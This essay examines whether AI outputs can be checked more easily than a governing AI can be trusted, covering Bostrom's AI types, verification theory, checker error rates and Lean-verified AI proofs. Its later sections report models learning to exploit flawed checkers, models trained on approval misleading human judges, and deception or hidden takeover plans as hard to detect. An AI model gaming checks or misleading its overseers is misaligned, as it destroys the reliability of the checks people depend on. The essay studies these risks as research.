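# Checking What an AI Produces Versus Trusting It to Govern

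## Oracles, genies, sovereigns and the argument from checking

According to the asymmetry argument in AI safety, people need stronger guarantees before they give a very capable AI standing authority over the world than before they use such a system for one limited job at a time. This is because they can examine the result of a limited job before using it, but cannot examine in advance everything a governing system will do.

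Suppose a health agency asks an AI to design a vaccine. The AI returns a molecular structure and a manufacturing recipe, and its role ends there. Chemists can make a small batch, toxicologists can test it on animals, a regulator can require trials with volunteers, and any of them can stop the process. Now suppose the world's governments permanently put an AI in charge of health policy. It decides which diseases get money, which drugs reach the market and when borders close, including during epidemics that no one has foreseen. There is no finished product to test. People could read the AI's plans for next year, but they would also be agreeing to the decisions it makes in all the years after that.

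The question is most acute for superintelligent AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the best-known book on the subject, defines superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that matters. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of that book, calls the definition "provocative but fuzzy", and it does not specify how far such a mind must surpass humans. The asymmetry argument does not depend on that detail, because it requires only a system whose work is beyond the experts who would have to assess it.

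### Bostrom's types

In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom sorts such systems by how they take and act on instructions. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Some oracles would answer only yes or no, while others would take open-ended questions and rank the possible answers. Katja Grace notes in *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, that narrow oracles with superhuman ability already exist, and she repeats Bostrom's example of the pocket calculator. Asked for a vaccine, an oracle would print a design.

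A genie, or task-limited AI, receives a high-level command, carries it out, and waits for the next one. Given the same request, it might run the laboratory and fill the vials itself. Bostrom thinks this makes it more dangerous than an oracle. He suggests that anyone planning to keep a genie tightly physically confined might do better to deny it access to the world and ask it for blueprints instead. He would also want a genie to do what its user meant, since following a command literally can produce results the user never wanted.

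A sovereign, in Bostrom's words, has "an open-ended mandate to operate in the world", which it uses to pursue broad goals that may lie far in the future, without waiting for orders. It does not have to rule anything. Grace points out that an AI with an office job and no ambition to control the world would count as a sovereign, and so would you if you were artificial. A participant in the discussion below the guide proposed self-driving cars and automated trading systems as present-day sovereigns, and industrial robots and GPS driving assistants as present-day genies. The asymmetry argument is about the much smaller class of sovereigns whose mandate covers the world or a large part of it.

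Definitions also differ on whether a sovereign accepts correction. Arbital is an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. The nearest equivalent to a sovereign in its *Strategic AGI typology* is an "autonomous AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which its designers intend to "neither require nor accept further direction". An AI that acts unprompted but still obeys an order to stop fits Bostrom's description of a sovereign but not Arbital's description of an autonomous AGI.

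Bostrom himself sees little difference between a genie and a sovereign. Designers could build either one to describe what it will do before doing it. A broad command can also make a genie act much like a sovereign. The single order "Eradicate measles" could take a genie a decade and involve the schools, borders and budgets of every country.

He adds that each type could more or less imitate the others. An operator could ask an oracle what a sovereign would do next, do it, and ask again. A sovereign could have the single goal of faithfully carrying out whatever orders it receives. Bostrom therefore sees no difference in what the types could ultimately achieve, and treats them as different approaches to keeping a superintelligence under control. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a survey of possible routes beyond human-level AI, goes further and argues that a language model answering questions in a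 world that persists from one answer to the next is already an agent that acts through text.

Bostrom resists ranking the types by safety, with oracles at the top and sovereigns at the bottom. An oracle or a genie serves whoever controls it, could give that person a decisive advantage over everyone else, and offers limited protection against foolish use. A sovereign, once running, is no longer open to hijacking by its operator. But his comparison suggests that oracles and genies are easier to check than sovereigns. Even an untrustworthy oracle might supply answers that are hard to find but easy to verify, and a genie can make its changes in stages, with a review after each. For a sovereign, Bostrom lists a "great necessity of getting it right on the first try", and "boxing", or confining a system to a few narrow channels, does not apply.

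An oracle is easiest to check on problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to confirm, as with a jigsaw puzzle. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on the weaknesses of such designs, gives the example of NP problems in computer science, whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly however long they took to find. When checking every answer would take too much effort, people can still verify a random sample, according to the essay.

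### When a task ends

The asymmetry argument concerns bounded tasks because a design, a proof or a filled vial exists only once the work on it has ended. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a limited part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" does not meet this definition, because more effort always yields more paperclips.

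Other goals fail less visibly. Arbital's example is the sorcerer's apprentice in the Disney film, who orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded workshop. Suppose the broomstick follows a scoring rule, or utility function, U, which is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise. This goal looks bounded because it concerns one cauldron and one morning, and a few buckets of water earn the highest possible score.

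The trouble comes from what the broomstick does with the score. It maximizes expected utility, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, and with scores of 1 and 0 this average is just the probability that the cauldron is full. By a principle known as Cromwell's rule, a careful reasoner never assigns probability 1 to a fact about the world. The broomstick's cameras might be faulty, or its memory corrupt. One more bucket lifts the probability from, say, 0.9990 to 0.9991, and the bucket after that lifts it again. There is then an endless series of courses of action π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, each more laborious than the last and each slightly better by the broomstick's own standard:

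E[U | π₁] < E[U | π₂] < E[U | π₃] < …

Arbital proposes changing the rule of choice so that the broomstick accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, carries it out, and does no more. This goal seems bounded, but it does not make the whole system safe. Flooding the workshop would also meet the 0.95 threshold, and the rule does not forbid the broomstick from destroying the world at five past one. Some process inside the AI might also have an unbounded aim, such as improving its use of memory as far as possible. A short, modest order therefore does not prove that the task is bounded, because the bound has to come from how the system chooses and acts.

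A bounded task produces an output, such as an answer, a proof, a program, a design or a plan. A policy, in the technical sense, is the rule, explicit or not, that determines what a system does in every situation it may meet. The broomstick's policy covers what it does when a bucket leaks and when the apprentice comes at it with an axe. A government's published health policy is a finite document, but the policy of an AI in charge of world health would also determine what the AI does in every case the document leaves out.

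Every AI has a policy, including the vaccine designer. But the vaccine it designs is separate from that policy, and people can take the design elsewhere and study it without knowing much about the system that made it. With a permanent health ruler, people would be accepting the policy itself.

### Why a task-limited AI may be easier to make safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, explained on Arbital why builders might aim for a task-limited AI instead of a sovereign. *Task-directed AGI*, a page on the site, gives the main reasons. The system can ask its user questions before and during a task, so a doubtful case need not become a disaster if the system recognizes it as doubtful. Its tasks also end and are confined to a limited region of space and time.

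A further reason is that a sovereign's builders would have to put more of human value into words. To order a cure for cancer safely, they must convey what counts as a cure and which side effects are unacceptable, such as the death of the patient. That is already hard, but a sovereign would need something closer to a complete account of what is good, because its decisions would affect everything people care about. The health ruler would have to weigh a year of an old person's life against a child's schooling, and privacy against early warning of an epidemic. The vaccine designer can leave such questions to the people who gave it the order.

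A task-limited AI may also need only limited material and cognitive abilities, as Yudkowsky observes in *Limited AGI* (2017). Its designers could then choose not to run a dangerous search, instead of having to make sure that the search returned the right answer. He does not think this is easy. More power helps with almost any goal, so the designers would have to suppress the drive towards it throughout the system. An AI can also often derive a forbidden skill from more general ones that it is allowed to keep.

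This design includes checking from the start. Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* requires that the AI find a plan that does the job without bad side effects, and that the user be able to verify, by asking further questions, that the plan is acceptable.

Building a task-limited AI instead of a sovereign might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", according to Arbital. It also creates a moral hazard. The people who give a task-limited AI its orders hold enormous power for as long as they use it, and each order brings a new temptation to abuse that power. With a sovereign, the temptation arises mainly during development, before the builders have much of an advantage over anyone else. Yudkowsky advises researchers to think about sovereigns first and list every problem they raise, because people who start with the easier design tend to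 drop problems from the list too soon.

Yudkowsky gave better than even odds that a sovereign is far harder to build "(and know that you've built)". He was replying to the researcher Paul Christiano, who doubted that an AI that takes its short-term orders from actual people is much safer than one that predicts what those people would order. The parenthesis is his remark that bears most directly on checking, because a team might build a sovereign with exactly the right goals and still have no good grounds for believing that it had done so. A responsible team in that position could not switch the system on.

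### The argument in steps

Bostrom's contrast between easily verified answers and a single first try, together with Yudkowsky's parenthesis, supplies the material for the asymmetry argument. Step by step, it runs:

1. People can inspect, test or reject the product of a bounded task before they use it.
2. Nobody can evaluate the policy of a world-governing system before it takes effect.
3. What people cannot check beforehand, they must trust on other and stronger grounds.

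Therefore a sovereign needs stronger guarantees than a task-limited AI.

A guarantee here means any reason, available before the system starts work, to believe that it will behave acceptably. It might be a mathematical proof, a long record of good conduct, or an understanding of the system's goals. One guarantee is stronger than another if it covers more situations or leaves less room for doubt. The conclusion is a comparison, so it allows that a task-limited AI is itself very dangerous. "Sovereign" has to mean a sovereign that governs, because the second premise does not apply to Grace's office worker.

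Critics can challenge the argument's premises and its conclusion. They can object to the first premise that a superintelligent product may be beyond any human's ability to judge, or may do its damage during the inspection or long after everyone has approved it. They can answer the second that people could try out a governing system in simulations or in a single province, and so learn a good deal about its policy before it rules anywhere else. They can answer the third that the power to correct or dismiss a ruler afterwards may be an adequate substitute for stronger guarantees, as it is with elected governments. They can also dispute the conclusion's division between two kinds of AI by arguing that a long enough series of bounded tasks, each properly checked and approved, might add up to government by AI.

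## What it means to check an output

The first premise of the asymmetry argument is only as strong as the checks people can make on an output before using it.

Checking an output means examining it for a property it should have, then accepting or rejecting it. For a vaccine, the property might be that it protects most adults and seriously harms almost nobody. The checker may be a person, a test, a program or another AI. Checking takes time, money and expertise, and the checker can make mistakes. The false acceptance rate, f, is the share of bad outputs that it accepts. The true acceptance rate, t, is the share of good outputs that it accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects.

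*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study of the programs that grade AI answers during training, defines the two error rates the same way and treats false acceptance as more dangerous. False acceptance is also more dangerous in the vaccine case, because people get a bad vaccine, whereas after a false rejection the health agency has to try again.

Both rates depend on the outputs as well as on the checker. A customs officer who catches most amateur smugglers may catch few professionals.

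### Easier, easy and reliable

People often confuse two claims about checking. The first is that checking is easier than producing, which can be true even when both are hard. For example, testing a vaccine may take years and thousands of volunteers, and inventing it may still have been harder. The second, stronger claim is that checking is easy enough for people to do whenever they need to.

The third claim is that checking is reliable, even when the producer selects outputs that will pass. A company does this when it runs fifty small trials and submits only the most flattering one, whether or not anyone there meant to deceive the regulator. Checking can be easy, and easier than producing, without being reliable in this sense. For example, forging a banknote takes great skill and looking at one takes a second, but a quick look won't catch a good forgery.

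The asymmetry argument works only if checks are reliable. If bad outputs regularly pass, the power to reject them does not help much, however little effort checking takes.

### What computer science shows

The theory of computation, especially the NP problems mentioned earlier, supports the belief that checking is easier than producing. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Suppose a host wants to seat 100 guests at ten tables of ten, with no two enemies at the same table. There are far too many seatings to try them all, but anyone with a plan can check it by looking up the 450 pairs of guests who share a table. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP can't be solved quickly, but nobody has proved this conjecture, which is known as P ≠ NP.

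The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the P ≠ NP conjecture tells us little about problems outside NP. NP contains only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, so the conjecture compares checking with producing only where checking is already easy. For other problems, checking can be harder than producing. Wentworth's example is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Writing one is easy, since a single line that prints "hello" will do. But no program can decide, for every program it might be given, whether that program halts. Running the program may not answer the question either, because one that is still running after a year might stop the next day or never.

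Several commenters replied that the producer should supply a proof that the program halts as well as the program itself, and that the checker should send back anything whose proof is too hard to follow. An example from another comment illustrates how this helps, though its author meant it as a case where checking is hard. It is easy to make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes. Recognising such a number unaided requires factoring it, and no known method for ordinary computers does this quickly when the number is large. But the producer knows the two primes, and once it reveals them the check is quick.

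Not every property has such convenient evidence. A single seating plan proves that a peaceful dinner is possible, but nobody knows of evidence that would always prove just as briefly that it is impossible. Claims about safety often resemble the second case because they are claims that something is absent. One commenter gives the example of a plan with no dangerous message hidden in it, where seeing the plan does not make the absence easy to confirm. The commenter suggests that it may be harder still to tell whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy for taking over the world. That question looks more like a problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is working out who wins a long board game under perfect play.

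A weak checker can verify answers to even these problems if it can ask questions. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that a checker with modest computing power can verify any claim in PSPACE by questioning a prover that has unlimited computing power but may be lying. Computer scientists write the theorem as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs.

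The method is easiest to follow for a counting problem. Imagine 100 switches and a list of conditions on them. The prover claims that exactly N of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings satisfy every condition. The checker can turn the conditions into a polynomial, p, that equals 1 for each setting that satisfies them and 0 for each setting that does not. The claim is now that the values of p over all settings add up to N. The checker can calculate any one of these values, but could never add up all 2¹⁰⁰. So the two proceed as follows, using remainders after division by a prime larger than 2¹⁰⁰:

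1. The prover adds up the values while leaving the first switch as an unknown, X, and sends the resulting formula, s(X). The checker confirms that s(0) + s(1) = N.
2. The checker picks a random number r and asks the prover to justify the value s(r), which is a claim about a sum over the other 99 switches.
3. They repeat this for each remaining switch. After 100 rounds there is nothing left to add up, and the checker calculates the last value from p directly.

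If N is wrong, the prover must send a false formula to pass the first test. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a false formula almost always gives a false value at a random r. The prover then has a new false claim to defend, and this repeats until the last round, when the checker can test the claim directly. If the formulas have degree at most 300 and the checker chooses among 10³¹ numbers, a lying prover goes undetected with probability below 1 in 10²⁶.

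This result helped inspire proposals for AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge, but it doesn't show how well humans judge. The theorem's checker follows its instructions without error and can't be tired or charmed. Human experts are less reliable, even in mathematics. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any map, was accepted for eleven years before another mathematician found an error in it.

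The theorem also applies only to exactly stated claims. In the comments on a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth imagines shopping for the fridge that is best by his own long-term values. If an AI gave him a mathematical proof that a certain fridge was the best, he could not verify it, because he does not understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof describes them correctly. Another commenter replied that choosing a fridge is not a hard computational problem, because nobody has stated it as a computational problem. That seems right, and it means that we can't use NP or PSPACE to predict how well people will judge a vaccine policy or a plan for peace.

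### Wentworth and Christiano

The evidence for that kind of judgement comes from experience, which Wentworth and Christiano interpret differently. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano objected to Yudkowsky's apparent view that people could not verify a powerful AI's contributions to alignment research. He wrote that in research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

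Wentworth writes in a 2024 post that if he picked a random object in his house, such as the keyboard or the refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually expect to find it bad in some way that he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers do not notice. He also describes people who adjust without thinking to a badly placed screen, get a sore neck hours later, and have trouble tracing the cause. He expects that alignment research people hand over to AI will likewise be bad in ways they do not notice, because they will not know what to look for.

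Commenters objected that Christiano claims only that checking is easier than producing, not that it is easy in general. Hidden flaws in a refrigerator count against this claim only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing the flaws. People can tell that a water bottle is watertight or that a pepper grinder grinds pepper without being able to make either, and they benefit greatly from buying them. The alignment researcher Mark Xu accused Wentworth of defending the claim that some properties are hard to check while relying on the stronger claim that all or most of the important ones are.

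Wentworth answered that he does not need the bold claim. He argued that even one hard-to-check property is enough to block the plan of delegating the work, if people will die when the system lacks that property. He suggested two examples of what would be hard to check, namely whether the system is strategically deceptive and whether its notion of "human" extends to new cases the way ours does.

The best reply on Christiano's side, made in the earlier discussion of halting programs, was that it is very hard to tell whether software has a security hole but usually easy to confirm one that someone points out, and AI systems could do the pointing. Wentworth countered that if some flaws were too subtle to confirm even then, we would mostly not notice them, so our failure to find examples proves little. His opponent answered that people can look for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm,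 and can settle an argument about a security hole by attacking the software. These replies do not answer a third participant's objection that fixing every flaw an AI reports does not show that there are no others.

The two sides are largely defending different claims. Christiano's comparison is enough for most work, because a customer who rejects some of the bad products and keeps the good ones is better off. But it is not enough when accepting a single bad output could be catastrophic, because then the checker's actual error rate has to be very low.

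### How many accepted outputs are bad

Someone about to use an accepted output wants to know how likely it is to be bad. The false acceptance rate does not answer this by itself, because the answer also depends on g, the share of good outputs among everything the producer submits. Out of all submissions, a fraction (1 − g)f are bad and pass, while a fraction gt are good and pass. The share of accepted outputs that are bad is therefore

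(1 − g)f / ((1 − g)f + gt).

A checker might pass every good output and 5 percent of bad ones (t = 1, f = 0.05). If 90 percent of submissions are good, only about 0.6 percent of the outputs it accepts are bad. If 10 percent of submissions are good, 31 percent of the outputs the same checker accepts are bad. The following table gives the results for other false acceptance rates, again with t = 1.

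| False acceptance rate f | 90% of submissions good | 50% good | 10% good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 4.8% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 2.7% | 20% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 33% | 82% |

The right-hand column matters most for very difficult tasks, where even a capable producer may usually fail. If only one output in a thousand is good, then at f = 0.05 about 98 percent of accepted outputs are bad.

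Asking for new outputs until one passes makes it more likely that something will pass, but for a given task it does not change the chance that the accepted output is bad. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that this limits accuracy however much computing power the user uses, unless the checker never passes a bad output, as with a program that checks formal proofs. The experiments used short programming tasks and models that are now old, with a basic set of tests as the checker and a much larger set to find out which accepted programs were correct. Across a mixture of tasks, programs accepted after more attempts were more likely to be wrong, because the models solved the easy tasks within a few tries and wrong programs made up more of the passes on the hard tasks that remained.

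If a false acceptance does four times as much harm as a correct program does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. If the harm is great enough, it is better not to try at all. In the 31 percent case above, for example, each accepted output brings an average gain of 0.69 and an average loss of 4 × 0.31 = 1.24.

### When the producer adapts to the checker

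So far f has been a fixed number, but it rises if the producer searches for outputs that pass, or if its developers train it on the checker's verdicts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* points out that repeated feedback is enough to cause this, even if the producer can't see how the checker works.

Searching through repeated revisions can help an attacker get a wrong output past a check. In SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software repair tasks, automatic tests decide whether a repair is acceptable. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that an attacker trying to get a wrong repair past the tests succeeded on 18.4 percent of the sampled tasks in a single attempt, and on 28.5 percent when able to keep revising.

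Training can have a much larger effect, depending on the kind of error the checker makes. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the verdicts on 40 percent of the mathematics questions during training. The model's accuracy still rose from 5 to 72 percent, close to the 76 percent it reached with correct verdicts, because random mistakes have no pattern for a model to learn. In another experiment, the researchers planted a flaw in the checker that the model could learn to trigger. The model's accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent without the flaw.

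Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured the damage from training a model against a flawed checker, in a setting where they could compute the truth exactly. A small language model had to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request by naming the features of the request that decided the outcome. One checker tested only whether the named features were enough to decide it, so it overlooked irrelevant extras. After 150 rounds of training, this checker scored the model's explanations at 0.940 out of 1, while their true quality had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to add unnecessary features, and one late explanation named eight where three were enough. Training against an exact checker instead raised true quality to an average of 0.871.

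The lenient checker did harm in all ten repetitions, but the harm was clear in only seven, and the amount varied. Some other imperfect checkers, including one that used a language model as a judge, did no harm because they seldom ranked a worse explanation above a better one.

Training can improve or worsen the outputs depending on how many bad ones the checker accepts at the start, which is the quantity in the formula above. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) compares three cases in which the checker initially accepts two thirds of all outputs. When half of the accepted outputs were bad, the acceptance rate rose throughout the recorded training while the share of correct outputs fell. When 30 percent were bad, both rose at first, but the share of correct outputs later fell. When 10 percent were bad, both rose throughout.

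A checker may also miss more errors as the producer becomes more capable. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a checker without an answer key caught 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a stronger model's, so f, the share of wrong answers accepted, rose from 0.32 to 0.83. The stronger model also makes fewer mistakes, which may or may not compensate. If half of the weak model's answers were right, and the checker accepted right answers from both models at the same rate, the stronger model would need to get about 72 percent right for its accepted answers to be as trustworthy as the weak model's.

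The evidence on human checkers is less clear. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long story. In one version of the experiment, people accepted 41.0 percent of the model's wrong answers before it was trained to win approval and 65.1 percent afterwards. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the training. The automatic judge that stood in for human approval was not given the story, and the model was usually given too little of it to work out the answer. When they repaired these faults in another version of the experiment and switched to a newer model that reasoned step by step, training raised the model's accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They did not repeat the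 test with human judges, and they accept that training on human approval can reward misleading people. Their result suggests the danger is greatest when the checker cannot see enough to reward a correct answer.

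## Superhuman proofs that a computer can check

The case for the first premise is strongest in mathematics. In November 2026 mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in their field, before they understood it. They had excellent reason to, because computers had checked every step.

### Lean, its kernel and Mathlib

A formal proof derives its conclusion from the axioms of mathematics by fixed rules of logic, with every step written out. Such proofs are far too long for people to check by hand, so mathematicians check them with programs called proof assistants. The most popular is Lean, which is also a programming language. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while he was at Microsoft.

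A person or an AI may find a Lean proof by any means, including luck, but the proof counts only if Lean's kernel accepts it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that the kernel is the small component that every proof has to pass. Users therefore have to trust the kernel, but not the proof's author.

Authors can cite results from Mathlib, a shared library that more than 700 people have helped to write, instead of starting from the axioms each time. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

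Until recently the main obstacle to producing formal proofs was labour. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took roughly 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function, ζ, is a function of complex numbers that encodes the primes. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that if Riemann was right, mathematicians can put the tightest possible bound on the error in their estimates of how many primes lie below a given number.

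On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper setting out the argument. He explained in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading one at a page a minute for eight hours a day would take almost a year and a half.

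The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib declared "full confidence" in the proof. They had worked through four questions from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to judging AI-written Lean code that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted on the Xena blog eight days before the release.

The first was whether the formal statement is really the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained a definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. In ordinary notation it reads:

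For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any n = 0, 1, 2, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The condition on n excludes the zeros that Riemann set aside, and the condition s ≠ 1 excludes the one point where the zeta function has no proper value. A number theorist can check this in a few minutes.

Next, the code had to compile, meaning that Lean could process all of it without errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled on the day of the release. Dozens of other people also compiled them and got the same exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes containing the bare logical steps.

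Code can compile and still prove something other than what its author announces, for example because it redefines a term. Members of the community therefore wrote a "challenge" file, which states the theorem using only Mathlib's definitions and leaves the proof blank. Two independent programs, comparator and a mode of the checker con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that theorem. An author could also cheat by adding the conclusion as an axiom, but Sutherland found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

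The proof might still have exploited a bug in the kernel. Several people have written their own checkers for Lean proofs, in different programming languages, and these are unlikely to all contain the same mistake. The checker nanoda accepted the full proof after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Con-leche accepted 1,468,418 definitions, theorems and other declarations in just over three minutes on 64 threads. An older version of con-leche had neither accepted nor rejected the proof because it did not support one kind of definition in it. The checkers worked on the exported file, so any malicious code in the original could not interfere with them.

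On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Lean's kernel and the five other checkers supplied with Lean all accepted it, as Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

A second proof appeared on 20 November, and people had less reason to accept it than the one nobody could read. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the 940-page draft, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it, Torres reports.

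### Bugs in the checker

Maier observes that new proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. A checker for such proofs therefore needs an extremely low false acceptance rate. Suppose one submission in a million is correct and the checker passes every correct one. If it also passes one in every million wrong proofs, half the proofs it accepts are wrong. If it passes one in every billion, that share falls to about 0.1 percent.

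A bug in the kernel can ruin these odds, because an author who knows about it may be able to get any statement accepted. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Mathematicians have neither proved this nor found an exception.

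Lean's kernel accepted Kumar's proof, although it was invalid. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the failure to a missing check on one kind of definition. This allowed a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. A week-old version of nanoda also accepted the "disproof". It made the check that Lean's kernel lacked, but a different flaw, which its developers had just fixed, let the proof through.

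Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, concluded in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that independent checkers were not worth the effort, because he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher, using an AI specialised in cybersecurity, had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. A second checker therefore helps, but two checkers with separate flaws can still fail on the same proof.

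Joachim Breitner's answer was con-leche, a checker with a proof of its own reliability. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under his supervision. The proof establishes that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, so con-leche can accept a contradiction only if set theory contains one. This guarantee covers mistakes in Lean's logic as well as in the checker's code.

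The proof about con-leche does not cover the software that turns the checker into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the checker into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same procedure. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both languages' supporting software. The reasoning is circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. But a mistake would now have to survive that check and also make several other programs accept a false proof.

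Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. But the defence does not rely on AI systems behaving well, which matters more for the asymmetry argument. People can check a proof even if they completely distrust the system that produced it.

### The part that people still have to check

Lean can establish that a proof meets its specification, the formal statement of the theorem, but not that the statement means what people intended. The false acceptance rate for wrong proofs may be practically zero, but the rate for wrong statements depends on who reads them.

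Buzzard gives an example of a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The Lean statement uses "natural numbers" for a, b and c, which in Lean include 0, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the statement. Mistakes are dangerous when they make a statement easier to prove. If someone accidentally required a to be both greater and less than 10, no number would meet both conditions, so the theorem would be trivially true and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

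The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favourable case. Its formal statement is one line long and uses definitions that mathematicians had vetted before there was any proof, so neither Claude nor Alpöge could shape the specification to suit the proof. The proof's 17 million lines did not need the same scrutiny, because a mistake in any of them would have made the checkers reject it. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) recommends overseeing AI more generally in this way, with a verifier checking the answer and a human checking the question.

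Many important statements are longer. One team needed over 10,000 lines of Lean on top of Mathlib to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Another team formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines in a library written by AI, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that the system had managed to prove it. This is some evidence, because a random error would probably have made the statement false, but it does not rule out an error that made the statement easier to prove.

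Sometimes the theorem proved in code is not the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper announced a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw Lean code attached to the paper might easily have assumed it did.

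### When the written proof differs from the Lean proof

We may learn little about a paper from the formal proof published alongside it, even if the proof is correct and proves the right theorem. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air flow, can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes how about ten thousand agents found the proof in 88 hours and spent another 17 putting it into Lean and checking it. OpenAI also published a 166-page report giving the argument in ordinary mathematical prose.

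Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they do not match. One lemma in the report involves a function F and the function N⁻¹F that results from undoing a certain kind of differentiation. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest size that a function G or any of its derivatives up to order r ever reaches. The two versions then read:

Report: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

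Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The constants Cₘ and Kₘ do not depend on F. The Lean version is weaker because it needs control over one more derivative of F, which comes from a different way of making an infinite sum converge. The report and the Lean version differ more in how they bound the effect of pressure. The report's bound uses only the size of the gap between two solutions, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that gap varies and is proved by a different argument.

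Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean's acceptance of the proof gives no assurance that the report is right, though they do not claim that it is wrong. When an AI translates a written argument into Lean, it typically revises its attempt until Lean accepts the proof. This process does not test whether the Lean proof follows the same reasoning as the written argument, and if that argument contains a mistake, the AI has to depart from it to succeed.

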